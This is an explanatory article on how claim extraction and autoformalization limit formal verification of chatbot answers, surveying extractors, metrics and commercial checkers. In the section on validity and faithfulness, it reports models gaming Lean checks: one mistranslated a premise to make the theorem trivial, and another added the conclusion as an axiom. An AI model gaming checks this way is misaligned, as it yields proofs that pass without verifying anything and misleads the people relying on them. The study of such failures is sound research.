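# Claim extraction as the weak link in formally checking language model outputs

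## What a formal check of a text does and does not guarantee

In a formal check, software uses only the rules of logic to determine whether a statement follows from other statements. Mathematicians use such software to confirm proofs, and engineers use it to show that a program cannot misbehave in some specified way. In recent years, companies and researchers have begun to apply it to the output of language models. The software cannot work on prose directly, so another system, usually a language model, must first break the answer into separate statements and rewrite them as logical formulas. The check can give a mathematical guarantee about the formulas, but there is no guarantee that they accurately represent the answer.

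Much of the demand for formal checks comes from businesses that are held responsible for what their chatbots write. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers have been making companies pay when a chatbot fills a gap with an invented answer that sounds like policy. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) give the example of an airline chatbot that wrongly declares a customer eligible for a refund. Most of them work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells a checker for such policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" to companies in regulated industries. Some AI safety researchers hope for much more. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* discusses "guaranteed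 safe AI", a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues that developers write a formal safety specification and then look for proofs that an AI system meets it.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether a parent can take a certain blood-pressure drug, and gets this answer (the drug and the trials are invented):

> (1) Two trials suggest that drug D may lower blood pressure. (2) Some patients in the larger trial stopped treatment early. (3) The company stopped the trial, and the regulator opened an inquiry. (4) Your mother has no heart disease, so she can take it safely.

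The model that wrote the answer is the *generator*. A check begins with *claim extraction*, which turns free text into a list of claims, and the component that does this is the *extractor*. A *claim* is a single statement that a reader can judge true or false without the rest of the text. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, narrow this to statements that evidence can objectively show to be true or false. For the answer above, an extractor might plausibly return:

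- (a) Drug D lowers blood pressure.
- (b) Two trials examined the effect of drug D on blood pressure.
- (c) Some patients in the larger trial of drug D stopped treatment early.
- (d) The company stopped a trial of drug D.
- (e) The regulator opened an inquiry.
- (f) The user's mother has no heart disease.
- (g) The user's mother can take drug D safely.

Each line reads well enough alone, but the list omits parts of the answer. It leaves out "suggest" and "may" from sentence (1), the statement that the company stopped the larger trial, and any link between that decision and the inquiry. It also leaves out the "so" in sentence (4), which presented the absence of heart disease as the reason the drug is safe. Another extractor would lose other things. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model to copy claims exactly as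 they stand, even implausible ones. With that prompt, claim (a) would probably keep its "may", but the "so" would still have no place in a list of standalone sentences.

The next step is *formalization*, which translates each claim into a logical language that software can process. (It is usually called *autoformalization* when a model does the translating.) Claim (f) might become ¬HeartDisease(mother), where ¬ means "not", and claim (g) might become Safe(mother). These names are labels for human readers. Software would treat Safe(mother) the same way if the label were Q7, because a valid argument, on the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, has to hold whatever its non-logical words mean.

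The *verifier* is the component that gives the verdict on a claim. In a formal check, it is a solver or a proof assistant. A *solver* is software that decides whether formulas are consistent or follow from one another. To check whether claim (g) follows from claim (f) and a set of prescribing rules, it searches for a situation in which the rules and (f) are true but (g) is false. If none can exist, (g) follows. If the solver finds one, it can return that situation as a counterexample.

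A *proof assistant* such as Lean uses a small trusted program to check every step of a proof that a person or a model has written out. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing these proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof, however much nonsense a model produces along the way. The approach now works for very large proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that the company's model Claude wrote in 11 days.

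The verdict depends on the rules R, the answer's premises P, and its conclusion C. If R and P together entail C, the conclusion follows. If they entail ¬C, the conclusion is wrong under the rules. Often they entail neither, and the question stays open until someone supplies more facts. A checker must also test whether P contradicts R, because a contradiction entails everything and the software would otherwise approve any conclusion. Bayless and colleagues give that case a separate verdict.

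### Validity and faithfulness

One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An argument is *valid* if its premises entail its conclusion. A solver or proof assistant certifies only validity, and a valid argument can have false premises and a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: if we charge high university fees, only the rich will enroll; we charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enroll. The conclusion follows whether or not high fees have that effect. Similarly, a proof from claim (f) to claim (g) stays valid even if the mother does have heart disease, in which case the advice may hurt her.

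Much sensible reasoning also fails the test, so a verdict of "does not follow" does not mean the reasoning was bad. If every swan anyone has observed is white, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be white, but that does not follow logically. The step from two trials to a probable effect of drug D is the same kind of inference.

Then there is the translation. A claim or formula is *faithful* if it keeps the meaning of the text it came from. Suppose that the leaflet for drug D reads: "Patients with neither heart disease nor kidney disease can take this drug safely." A faithful formula is

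∀x ((¬HeartDisease(x) ∧ ¬KidneyDisease(x)) → Safe(x)),

or in words, for every patient x, if x has no heart disease and no kidney disease, then x can take the drug safely. From this rule and claim (f), claim (g) does not follow, and a solver will produce the counterexample of a mother with kidney disease. Now suppose that the translating model drops a condition and writes

∀x (¬HeartDisease(x) → Safe(x)).

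With this rule, claim (g) does follow. The solver's proof is correct, and anyone can rerun it to confirm that, but the leaflet still does not support the advice.

Models make errors of this sort in practice. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, treat validity and faithfulness as independent properties. They gave two models short sets of English premises and had them write both the formulas and the proofs in Lean. In one problem, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A faithful proof needs a rule that connects results in a place with the Games held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, identical to the conclusion, so nothing remained to prove. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would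 make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Lean accepted both proofs. GPT-5 reported its answer as uncertain, but DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered "true", so scoring only the final answers would not have revealed its mistranslation.

The wording of commercial verdicts looks too strong. AWS's documentation page *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding* defines a valid finding as one in which the claims are "definitively true and logically implied by the premises". A solver can establish the logical implication, but only between formulas. Establishing that the claims are true also requires that the premises are true and that the formulas match both the policy document and what the chatbot wrote, and no solver checks this.

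Entailment gives a partial test of the extraction step. Metropolitansky and Larson require that the extracted claims be true whenever the source text is true. Claim (a) fails because two trials might suggest an effect that drug D does not have. Claim (e) passes. Because the test checks only whether the text entails the claims, it can catch exaggerations and inventions but not omissions. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore ask separately whether the claims capture all the verifiable information in the text.

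### Program code and prose

Formal checks have a strong record on software, partly because the meaning of a program is not open to debate as the meaning of a sentence is. A processor or programming language can have a formal definition that settles what each instruction does. A proof can then be about the code itself, with no need for an extractor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

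Even with code, people must first decide what to prove, and they usually start in English. Byron Cook, a distinguished scientist at Amazon, gave an example in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Many compliance regimes require that all data "at rest" be encrypted. Before engineers can write the formula, they have to decide whether a toy cipher from a cereal box counts as encryption, and whether data is at rest if it circles the world through a network and never reaches a disk. Cook called this by far the hardest part of the work. Keles (2026) makes a related complaint about the phrase "formally verified software" in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. The proofs need no outside review, but the definitions and models behind them do, and Keles wants anyone who announces a verification to state which properties of which object it covers.

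Engineers face the same limit when they translate written requirements for safety-critical systems into formulas. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the verification tool checks that each formula is well formed, and a second language model judges whether the formula matches the document's intent. The tool can therefore reject a formula with a missing bracket, but not a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

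With a chatbot's answer, the difficulty affects both the rules and the answer, because both are in English. No definition settles what "suggest", "safely" or "the trial" means in the answer about drug D. The rules also get much more human attention than the answers. A company writes its rules once, and an expert can go through odd cases, see what the formulas imply and correct them, a process Cook described. Answers arrive all day, and a model translates each one immediately, without human review. Cook's team has models produce several translations of the same text and uses a theorem prover to check whether they agree. Cook cited the remaining doubt as the reason for a figure of 99% rather than 100%.

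Mathematics is easier in this respect too. A reader who wants to trust the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can ignore nearly all of the 13 million lines. If Lean itself is sound, they only need to confirm that one short formal statement about whole numbers, together with the definitions it uses, matches the theorem. The four-sentence answer about drug D yields seven claims. Each needs that kind of comparison, and none is as exact as an equation.

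### Checking against evidence and checking against rules

Many checkers that start with claim extraction then search for documents relevant to each claim and have a language model judge whether the documents support it. Metropolitansky and Larson describe this strategy, usually called "decompose-then-verify", as common for long answers full of facts. These evidence checkers use no formal logic, so even their last step offers no proof. Rule checkers, such as the one Bayless and colleagues built for company policies, use a solver for the last step, which compares the claims with a fixed set of formal rules.

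The two families of checker suit different parts of an answer. An evidence checker could look up claims (b) and (c) in a register of clinical trials, but it could not verify claim (f), because no public document records whether this user's mother has heart disease. A rule checker would take (f) as a premise and work out whether (g) follows from it under the prescribing rules, but it could not verify that the two trials took place.

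Evidence checkers and rule checkers both depend on the list of claims. Metropolitansky and Larson show how an evidence checker can go wrong on a claim that looks harmless. In their example, a sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. The extractor returns "John Smith supports government regulations". A search then finds that Smith opposes regulation in health care, and the checker marks the claim false, although nothing it found contradicts the original sentence. A rule checker given the same shortened claim would pass it to the solver as a premise and correctly derive conclusions from something the text never stated.

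Omission is harder to notice because a statement that never reaches the list gets no verdict. The extraction method in *VERISCORE* (2024), an evidence checker, ignores advice and subjective opinion because it treats them as unverifiable. This rule is sensible for measuring how factual a text is, but applied to the answer about drug D, it could well remove claim (g). The checker might then approve every claim on its list without examining the one the user is most likely to act on.

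## How extractors turn prose into claims

An extractor is usually an ordinary language model prompted with a passage, an instruction and often a few worked examples. It returns a list of claims. Researchers have tried many versions, which differ in how much text the model sees at once, what it skips, how small the claims are and how much context each one carries. Most were meant for evidence checkers, but developers of rule checkers must make the same choices before any claim can be turned into a formula.

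### From FActScore to VeriScore

Many later methods build on *FActScore*, a measure of how factual a model's long answers are. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, which a single verdict per sentence would hide. They chose a smaller unit, the *atomic fact*, which is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information.

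They asked models for biographies, with prompts such as "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. OpenAI's InstructGPT then split the text into atomic facts, and human annotators or another model compared each fact with Wikipedia. The score of an answer y is its *factual precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all extracted claims:

f(y) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[a is supported by C], summed over every a in A,

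where A is the list of atomic facts in y, C is the trusted source, and the bracket counts 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers. With human annotators as judges, ChatGPT scored 58%. Every fact has the same weight, so a wrong profession costs no more than a wrong middle name.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they are specific and rarely debatable. The method works less well on other text. Even in biographies, the extractor leaves pronouns as they are, so nobody can check the resulting claims without knowing who the pronouns refer to. *VERISCORE* gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty.

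Jerry Wei and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE keeps FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps. A model first rewrites each claim to replace vague references, then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. SAFE also uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that this lets the checker use current information.

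SAFE also came with a new score, F1@K, because a model can get high factual precision by writing one safe sentence and stopping. F1@K is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R = min(S/K, 1) is a form of recall. S is the number of supported claims, and K is the number a good answer should contain. If an answer makes ten claims, eight of them supported, and K is 20, then P is 0.8, R is 0.4 and the score is about 0.53.

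SAFE still turns nearly everything into claims. *VERISCORE* reports that annotators found claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number" in SAFE's output. SAFE split a statement that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. The extra steps were also slow, taking 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4, and the relevance check deleted some claims that a search could have settled.

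VeriScore does the whole extraction in one step and narrows what counts as a claim. Its prompt asks for single events or states, each with the modifiers needed to identify it, such as a time or a place. The model receives the user's question and the sentence in focus, along with up to three sentences before it and at most one after. It extracts claims only from the sentence in focus and uses the rest to fill in names. It skips advice, opinions and fiction, so creative stories yielded only 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with 2.08 for biographies.

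### Claimify, stage by stage

VeriScore relies on the neighboring sentences to clarify what each phrase means. Sometimes a phrase is still ambiguous in context, and a model that has to return a self-contained claim will then pick one reading. Metropolitansky and Larson designed their method, Claimify, to detect such cases. It has four stages, and each of the last three uses a separate prompt.

The first stage is ordinary software that splits an answer into sentences. Each sentence goes to the later stages with the user's question and up to five preceding sentences. The second stage, selection, also gets up to five following sentences.

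In the selection stage, a model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It can reject the sentence, keep it, or rewrite it without the unverifiable parts. For example, it cut "mind blowing speeds" from a sentence about neutron stars and kept the figure of 600 rotations per second. It rejected a sentence that began "This could revolutionize transplantation", on the grounds that "could" signals speculation. Claimify runs this stage three times, and a sentence moves on only if at least two runs find verifiable content.

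The third stage is disambiguation. The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. In "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi", Taniguchi may have announced the project or created it. The model rewrites the sentence to make one reading explicit only if a group of readers, given the question and the context, would probably agree on that reading. Vague phrases such as "involved in the early days" do not count as ambiguous and can stay.

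Claimify discards an entire sentence if the model finds even one ambiguity that it cannot resolve. For example, it discarded a sentence that cited CNN on solar power because the model could not date the phrase "10 years from now" or tell whether a forecast about the US electricity grid came from CNN or from the writer. The discarded sentence also stated that solar power emits no greenhouse gas, a claim that neither ambiguity affected.

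Sentence (3) of the answer about drug D is "The company stopped the trial, and the regulator opened an inquiry." Most readers would probably take "the trial" to mean the larger trial, because sentence (2) mentions it. Without sentence (2), "the trial" could mean either of the two trials in sentence (1). Claimify would then probably drop all of sentence (3), including the claim about the inquiry.

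In the fourth stage, decomposition, the model restates the sentence as explicitly as it can, estimates how many claims to expect and then lists them. It has to keep attributions. If the sentence says that John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the claim must be about what John highlights, because "transparent communication is important" would be a different claim. Finally, the model adds missing context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark the words the model inferred, which Metropolitansky and Larson consider less reliable than the rest.

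Discarding unclear sentences keeps invented readings from reaching the verifier, but it also leaves out claims. In Claimify's test, sentences that failed disambiguation and malformed sentences together made up 9% of the 6,490 sentences, so the loss there was limited. For a rule checker, though, a single missing premise can make a sound conclusion look unsupported. Claimify labels each sentence it discards for ambiguity, so a product built on it could show users which parts of an answer were not checked.

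### No natural size for a claim

There is no clear point at which a claim becomes "atomic," meaning that it cannot be split further. Metropolitansky and Larson show this with the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban." The obvious split gives one claim per state, but an extractor could also list that at least one state has such a ban, that California has a ban of some kind, and even that California exists. They left atomicity out of their evaluation for this reason, and because earlier studies had not found that smaller claims consistently improve fact-checking.

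Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, drew on philosophy to decide how far to split a sentence. Bertrand Russell held that the simplest facts either give an individual a property or relate individuals to one another. Wanner and colleagues combined this with a linguistic theory that treats events as individuals too, and used both to split 21 example sentences by hand. With these examples in the prompt, a model produced an average of 43.5 claims per biography. Earlier methods had produced between 20.2 and 32.9 for the same biographies, a spread that Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite as evidence that the field has no rigorous definition of an atomic fact. Even the new method did not reach the smallest units, since it left the month, day and year together when it split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death.

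The worked examples in a prompt seem to affect claim size more than the wording of the instruction does. FActScore's instruction is "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts", while another method tells the model to split the sentence "as much as possible". When Wanner and colleagues used both instructions with the same examples, they got identical lists of claims for a test sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Changing the examples may therefore change the claims a good deal, even if the instruction stays the same.

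Extractors also differ in how many sentences they treat as containing a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson ran several methods with the same model on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. SAFE found claims in 98.7% of sentences and produced 24,185 claims. Claimify found claims in 58.3% of sentences and produced 12,533, while VeriScore found claims in 40.4% and produced 7,475.

Differences between extractors change the score even when the text stays the same. Suppose a sentence says that California and New York have banned plastic bags, but only California has. An extractor that returns one claim per state gives the sentence a factual precision of 50%. If it also returns "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists", precision rises to 75%, although the sentence is no more accurate.

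This kind of split affects a solver less, because "A and B" has the same consequences as A and B listed separately. A split matters much more when it separates a condition, a date or a reason from its statement.

### Small claims and missing context

*Decontextualization* restores missing context to a claim so that it keeps its original meaning when someone reads it alone. Even a claim that looks complete, such as "John Smith supports government regulations," can get the wrong verdict without the podcast episode it came from.

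It is hard to tell from a claim alone how much context it needs. Metropolitansky and Larson contrast the Smith claim with one about "the court" that helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. The court claim looks incomplete, but only one court fits the description. In their view, missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the checker's verdict.

Adding too much context can also make a claim harder to verify. Gunjal and Durrett discuss a claim that "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing the pronoun with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a search may find another person of that name, so the claim should specify the Swedish footballer. But if the claim also includes her birth date and club, a document that confirms the medal without mentioning those details no longer supports the whole claim.

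*Molecular facts* are a proposed compromise, defined by two criteria. First, the rewritten claim, read alone, must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original claim was in its context. Second, among the rewrites that meet this condition, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. A widely reported detail, such as a person's profession, is therefore better than an obscure one, provided that it identifies the right person.

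In practice nobody can count those documents, so Gunjal and Durrett approximate the criteria with two prompts. In the first, GPT-4 names the main subject of the claim and judges from its own knowledge whether several people or things share that name. If so, it chooses a kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or birth year. In the second, GPT-4 rewrites the claim with that detail. The procedure assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson object that it forces the model to resolve the ambiguity from memory, which could add errors not in the text.

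Gunjal and Durrett also measured how often surplus context changes a claim's verdict. They added context to claims from ChatGPT answers and picked out those that now contained more than one fact. For each of these, a model wrote an article that supported every fact in the answer except one of the added ones. With SAFE's rewriting prompt, the extra context changed 4% of all claims from supported to unsupported. With a simpler prompt, it changed 13%. A manual review confirmed that the added context was excessive in 44% of the first group and 73% of the second. In those cases, the checker would mark a correct statement as unsupported because of an error in the added context.

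The order of splitting and adding context also affects how many claims pass. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) uses an invented biography that describes the film director Quentin Tarantino as "one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". Splitting alone gives three claims. The claims that he was a director and that he was highly influential pass, while the claim that he worked in 1930s cinema fails. If a model adds context after splitting, "1930s" ends up in all three claims and they all fail. If it adds context before splitting, the sentence yields four claims and three pass, but one of those repeats the biography's opening statement that Tarantino is an American filmmaker.

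DnDScore gives the verifier a short and a longer version of each claim. The verifier judges the short version and uses the longer one only to interpret it. In the Tarantino case, it can identify "he" without having to confirm the 1930s each time. Average scores on the same set of biographies ranged from 33.0%, for splitting alone with FActScore's verifier, to 61.5%, for DnDScore with context added before splitting. This difference came entirely from the checking procedure, but the scores alone do not show which procedure was most accurate.

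A rule checker cannot use this solution directly. A solver works only from the formulas it receives, so any context that affects the conclusion has to be in a formula.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods each try to fix one part of the procedure. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed *FaStfact* to avoid extracting claims one sentence at a time. They inspected SAFE's output for a 19-sentence answer and counted 39 problem cases among 57 claims. Many were repetitions, and sentence-by-sentence extraction had also missed claims that depend on more than one sentence. FaStfact instead gives the extractor a chunk of text, from one sentence to the full answer. The model can then detect when a summary repeats an earlier paragraph, and it needs fewer calls. FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per answer, against about 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600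 for SAFE.

Some of the saving comes from skipping searches during verification. As the model extracts each claim, it also labels it as supported, unsupported, irrelevant or uncertain. If the label is definite and the model gives it a high enough probability, FaStfact doesn't search for evidence. The same model then both writes and judges these claims, so a misconception could pass through both steps without being checked against outside evidence. Larger chunks also mean that the extractor is no longer guaranteed to look at every sentence separately. Annotators who corrected FaStfact's lists added about two missing claims per answer.

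Another risk is that the extractor corrects errors in the text. If an answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the extractor wrote "Paris", the verifier would approve a claim that the answer never made. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* has the model copy claims verbatim. The system runs on consumer hardware, using small models that might be especially prone to this mistake. Verbatim copying limits decontextualization, because the extractor cannot replace a word like "it" with what the word refers to.

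Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, change the format of the claims. They start from triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, and attach further details as separate *qualifiers*. They compare the result with VeriScore and with RefChecker, a 2024 system that uses plain triples. The input is a sentence giving France's population in 2026 without its overseas departments:

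| Method | Output for the population sentence |
|---|---|
| RefChecker | Three triples: France has a population of 64.5 million; that population was recorded in 2026; that population excludes overseas departments |
| VeriScore | One sentence containing the figure, the year and the exclusion |
| TriQua | One triple for the figure, with the year and the exclusion as qualifiers |

If only the year is wrong, VeriScore's single claim fails completely. In TriQua, the verifier marks the part that is wrong, and the score counts the triple as one unit and each qualifier as another, so the sentence keeps two of its three points. The search still uses the full statement, so it doesn't look up a population figure without a year.

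This format is also closer to a logical formula than a sentence is, which might help a rule checker. But a qualifier in TriQua can modify only the main triple, not another qualifier. This makes it awkward to represent a sentence like "The company stopped the trial in March, according to one report, or in April, according to another", because each source qualifies a date.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, let the verifier determine the size of the claims. Their extractor is a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. It follows four steps in one call: find the verifiable content, make it self-contained, identify relationships such as cause, time or attribution, and then write the claims. The third step is unusual. For sentence (4) about drug D, it could in principle lead the extractor to keep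 the "so" and return a claim that the mother can take the drug *because* she has no heart disease.

Magomere and colleagues first trained the extractor to imitate the output of a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that receive a higher reward. The reward has three parts. For the first, the verifier judges the extracted claims, software combines the verdicts into one for the whole sentence, and the reward is higher when that verdict matches the known answer. For the second, another model scores each claim for qualities such as clear references and necessary qualifiers. The third part is for correct formatting. The trained extractor produced an average of 8.14 claims per input, compared with 22.92 for FActScore's prompt and 1.66 for DyDecomp, an earlier trained method.

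The extractor now suits its verifier, but a different verifier might work better with claims of another size. The reward could also encourage omissions. If a true sentence contains one detail the verifier cannot confirm, extracting that detail leads to the wrong verdict and a lower reward, while omitting it leads to the right verdict. The quality score does not correct for this, because it applies only to listed claims. Human raters gave the extracted claims high marks on every quality that Magomere and colleagues defined, including coverage, so the incentive may have done little harm in their tests.

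## Measuring what extraction leaves out or changes

People and models disagree about which claims belong on a correct list, so researchers cannot simply score an extractor's list against one. For *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split the same 277 sentences into claims. Their claim counts differed for 66 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of those. Metropolitansky and Larson need no reference list because they compare the claims with the source text, using three measures.

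### Entailment, coverage and decontextualization

The entailment score is the share of extracted claims that the source text entails. GPT-4o checks each claim against the sentence it came from, the surrounding text and the user's question. To test these checks, Metropolitansky and Larson labeled 80 claims by hand, and GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs on five.

*Coverage* is the share of a text's checkable content that appears in the extracted claims. The simplest test is whether an extractor returns at least one claim from every sentence that contains something verifiable, and none from the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson use the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" to show how coarse this test is. An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" passes, although it has lost both numbers.

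They therefore add a finer test. One prompt splits each sentence into *elements*, or separate pieces of information, and labels each as verifiable or not. A second prompt checks whether the extracted claims cover each element. In the flag sentence, an extractor scores higher if its claims include the 50 stars and lower if they state outright that the flag is iconic.

To test decontextualization, a model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, such as the podcast episode in the John Smith example. The system then searches separately for evidence on each version. If the evidence supports one version but not the other, the original claim needed the added context.

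Sometimes the verdicts agree only by accident. Suppose a sentence describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the extractor returns "Miller has been described as an architect." A search might find a page about a building architect named John Miller, which would seem to confirm the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson count such a result as undesirable too, because the evidence does not support the original sentence.

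### Results for four extractors

They applied the three measures to their 396 Copilot answers. Three annotators labeled the 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a verifiable claim, and judged that 63% of the sentences in the final sample did. Even this yes-or-no decision took practice. The annotators' agreement rose from 0.44 at the start to 0.72 in the final round, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

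Four extraction methods, all running on GPT-4o, produced 73,681 claims, or 73,229 without duplicates. DnD is the extraction prompt from DnDScore. The last column gives the share of claims with a desirable result in the context test, which used Google Search.

| Method | Claims entailed | Factual sentences with a claim | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out | Context test passed |
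|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 93.9% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 99.6% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 99.5% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 67.8% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

VeriScore and Claimify show no difference in faithfulness beyond chance, but VeriScore misses 44% of the verifiable elements and Claimify misses about 12%. DnD covers the most elements, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the text. SAFE covers as much as Claimify but also turns most of the opinions and speculation in the text into claims.

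The coverage figures depend on what counts as verifiable. The annotators' guidelines list "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation, so an extractor isn't penalized for skipping it. In the answer about drug D, an extractor might keep the two trials, drop what they suggest about blood pressure, and still score well. Claimify's prompts use the same idea of what is verifiable, which probably helps it in this comparison. The element scores also cover only the 81% of sentences where the model and the annotators agreed on whether there was anything to verify, so they leave out the sentences most open to dispute.

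The four methods barely differed in the context test. Adding context flipped the verdict for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. Some of these flips may be due more to the search than to the claim, since a longer query can bring up different pages. Most of the other undesirable results were like the Miller case.

### Why faithful claims can still miss most of a text

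A more recent manual audit gives better figures for both faithfulness and coverage. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract claims from biographies and from short texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of them then read 410 claims from 15 of these texts:

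- 409 claims (99.8%) were faithful to the text.
- 13 claims (3.2%) were faithful but made no sense without the surrounding text.
- Three claims were missing, which gives a recall of about 99.3%.

This recall is much higher than Claimify's 87.6%, but the two figures are hard to compare. A text that lists facts about a mountain contains few hedges, reasons or pieces of advice that extraction could drop. The two readers also looked for gaps in a finished list, and a reader can easily overlook an omission when the list reads well. Metropolitansky and Larson instead had a model list the elements of each sentence first. Fifteen texts is also a small sample, and the study's authors were auditing their own extraction step.

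Faithfulness and coverage can differ because faithfulness is a share of the claims on the list, while coverage is a share of the content in the text. An extractor that returned only claim (c), that some patients in the larger trial stopped treatment early, would be 100% faithful to the answer about drug D but would leave out the supposed benefit, the inquiry and the advice. Extractors can even raise their faithfulness by skipping the sentences that are hardest to restate, because those are the ones they are most likely to get wrong.

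Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, expresses the two measures as entailment in opposite directions and adds a third measure to penalize repetition. Let c be the original text and a₁, …, aₙ the claims:

- *Correctness* is the share of claims aᵢ that c entails.
- *Completeness* is the probability, according to a natural language inference (NLI) model, that a₁, …, aₙ together entail c. NLI is the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or leaves open another.
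- *Semantic entropy* is −Σ P(K) log P(K). Each K is a cluster of claims in which one entails another, and P(K) is the share of the claims in that cluster.

An extractor that returns the original sentence unchanged gets full marks for correctness and completeness, but its semantic entropy is zero because there is only one cluster. A list of unrelated, invented claims has high entropy but fails on correctness and completeness. Clustering also catches some padding. For example, "California exists" adds no new cluster because "California has banned plastic bags" already entails it.

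Huang trained a small NLI model to compute these scores. It was right 99.1% of the time on held-out examples that Huang had made, but only 72.0% of the time on MultiNLI, a standard NLI test. For training, Huang made incomplete lists by deleting whole claims, and incorrect claims by taking claims from other parts of the source material. Neither method produces a claim that matches the text except for a missing "may", so the 99.1% does not show that the model would detect that error.

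Huang also used the sum of the three scores as a reward for training an extractor. Correctness and completeness cannot exceed 1, but entropy keeps growing with the number of distinct claims. With equal weights and natural logarithms, going from four distinct claims to eight adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising correctness from 40% to 100% adds only 0.6. The reward may therefore train the extractor to split claims too finely.

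### The same text can give different lists

Each of these scores describes a single run of an extractor. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses twice with VeriScore in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a comparison of methods for training more factual models. The two runs gave identical claim lists for fewer than half of the responses.

Responses in this study typically yielded 25 to 30 claims, and one added or missing claim is enough to make two lists differ, so fewer than half of the lists may have differed in substance. Amatya and colleagues do not report how often the content changed. Still, a solver that always gives the same verdict on the same formulas could approve an answer on one run and reject it on the next because the extracted premises were different.

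Two of them also checked 300 claims by hand and agreed that 24 were not claims. They chose the sample to balance verdicts, so the share among all claims may differ. VeriScore extracted bare song titles, such as "One Moment More", from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported. In another biography, it twice counted the statement that someone was a community leader, the second time with "an" in place of "a". Both mistakes raise factual precision because neither makes a claim false.

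### From one claim to a whole answer

A small error rate per claim adds up over a long answer. If each claim is faithful with probability p, and errors are independent, then all n claims are faithful with probability pⁿ. Bouchard and colleagues extracted about 25 claims per response. With n = 25:

| Faithful claims | Answers in which all 25 claims are faithful |
|---|---|
| 99.8% (409 of 410, as in the audit) | about 94% |
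| 99% | about 78% |
| 95% | about 28% |

The same calculation applies to whether claims make sense on their own. In the audit, 96.8% did. At that rate, only about 45% of answers with 25 claims would have every claim make sense on its own.

Independence means that an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Errors probably cluster, though. If an extractor mistakes who "she" is, it may write the wrong name into every claim about her. Some texts are also harder than others. Suppose that claims from half of all answers are always faithful, and claims from the other half are faithful 90% of the time. The average would still be 95%, but about 54% of answers would be free of errors instead of 28%, and the remaining answers would have more errors each, on average.

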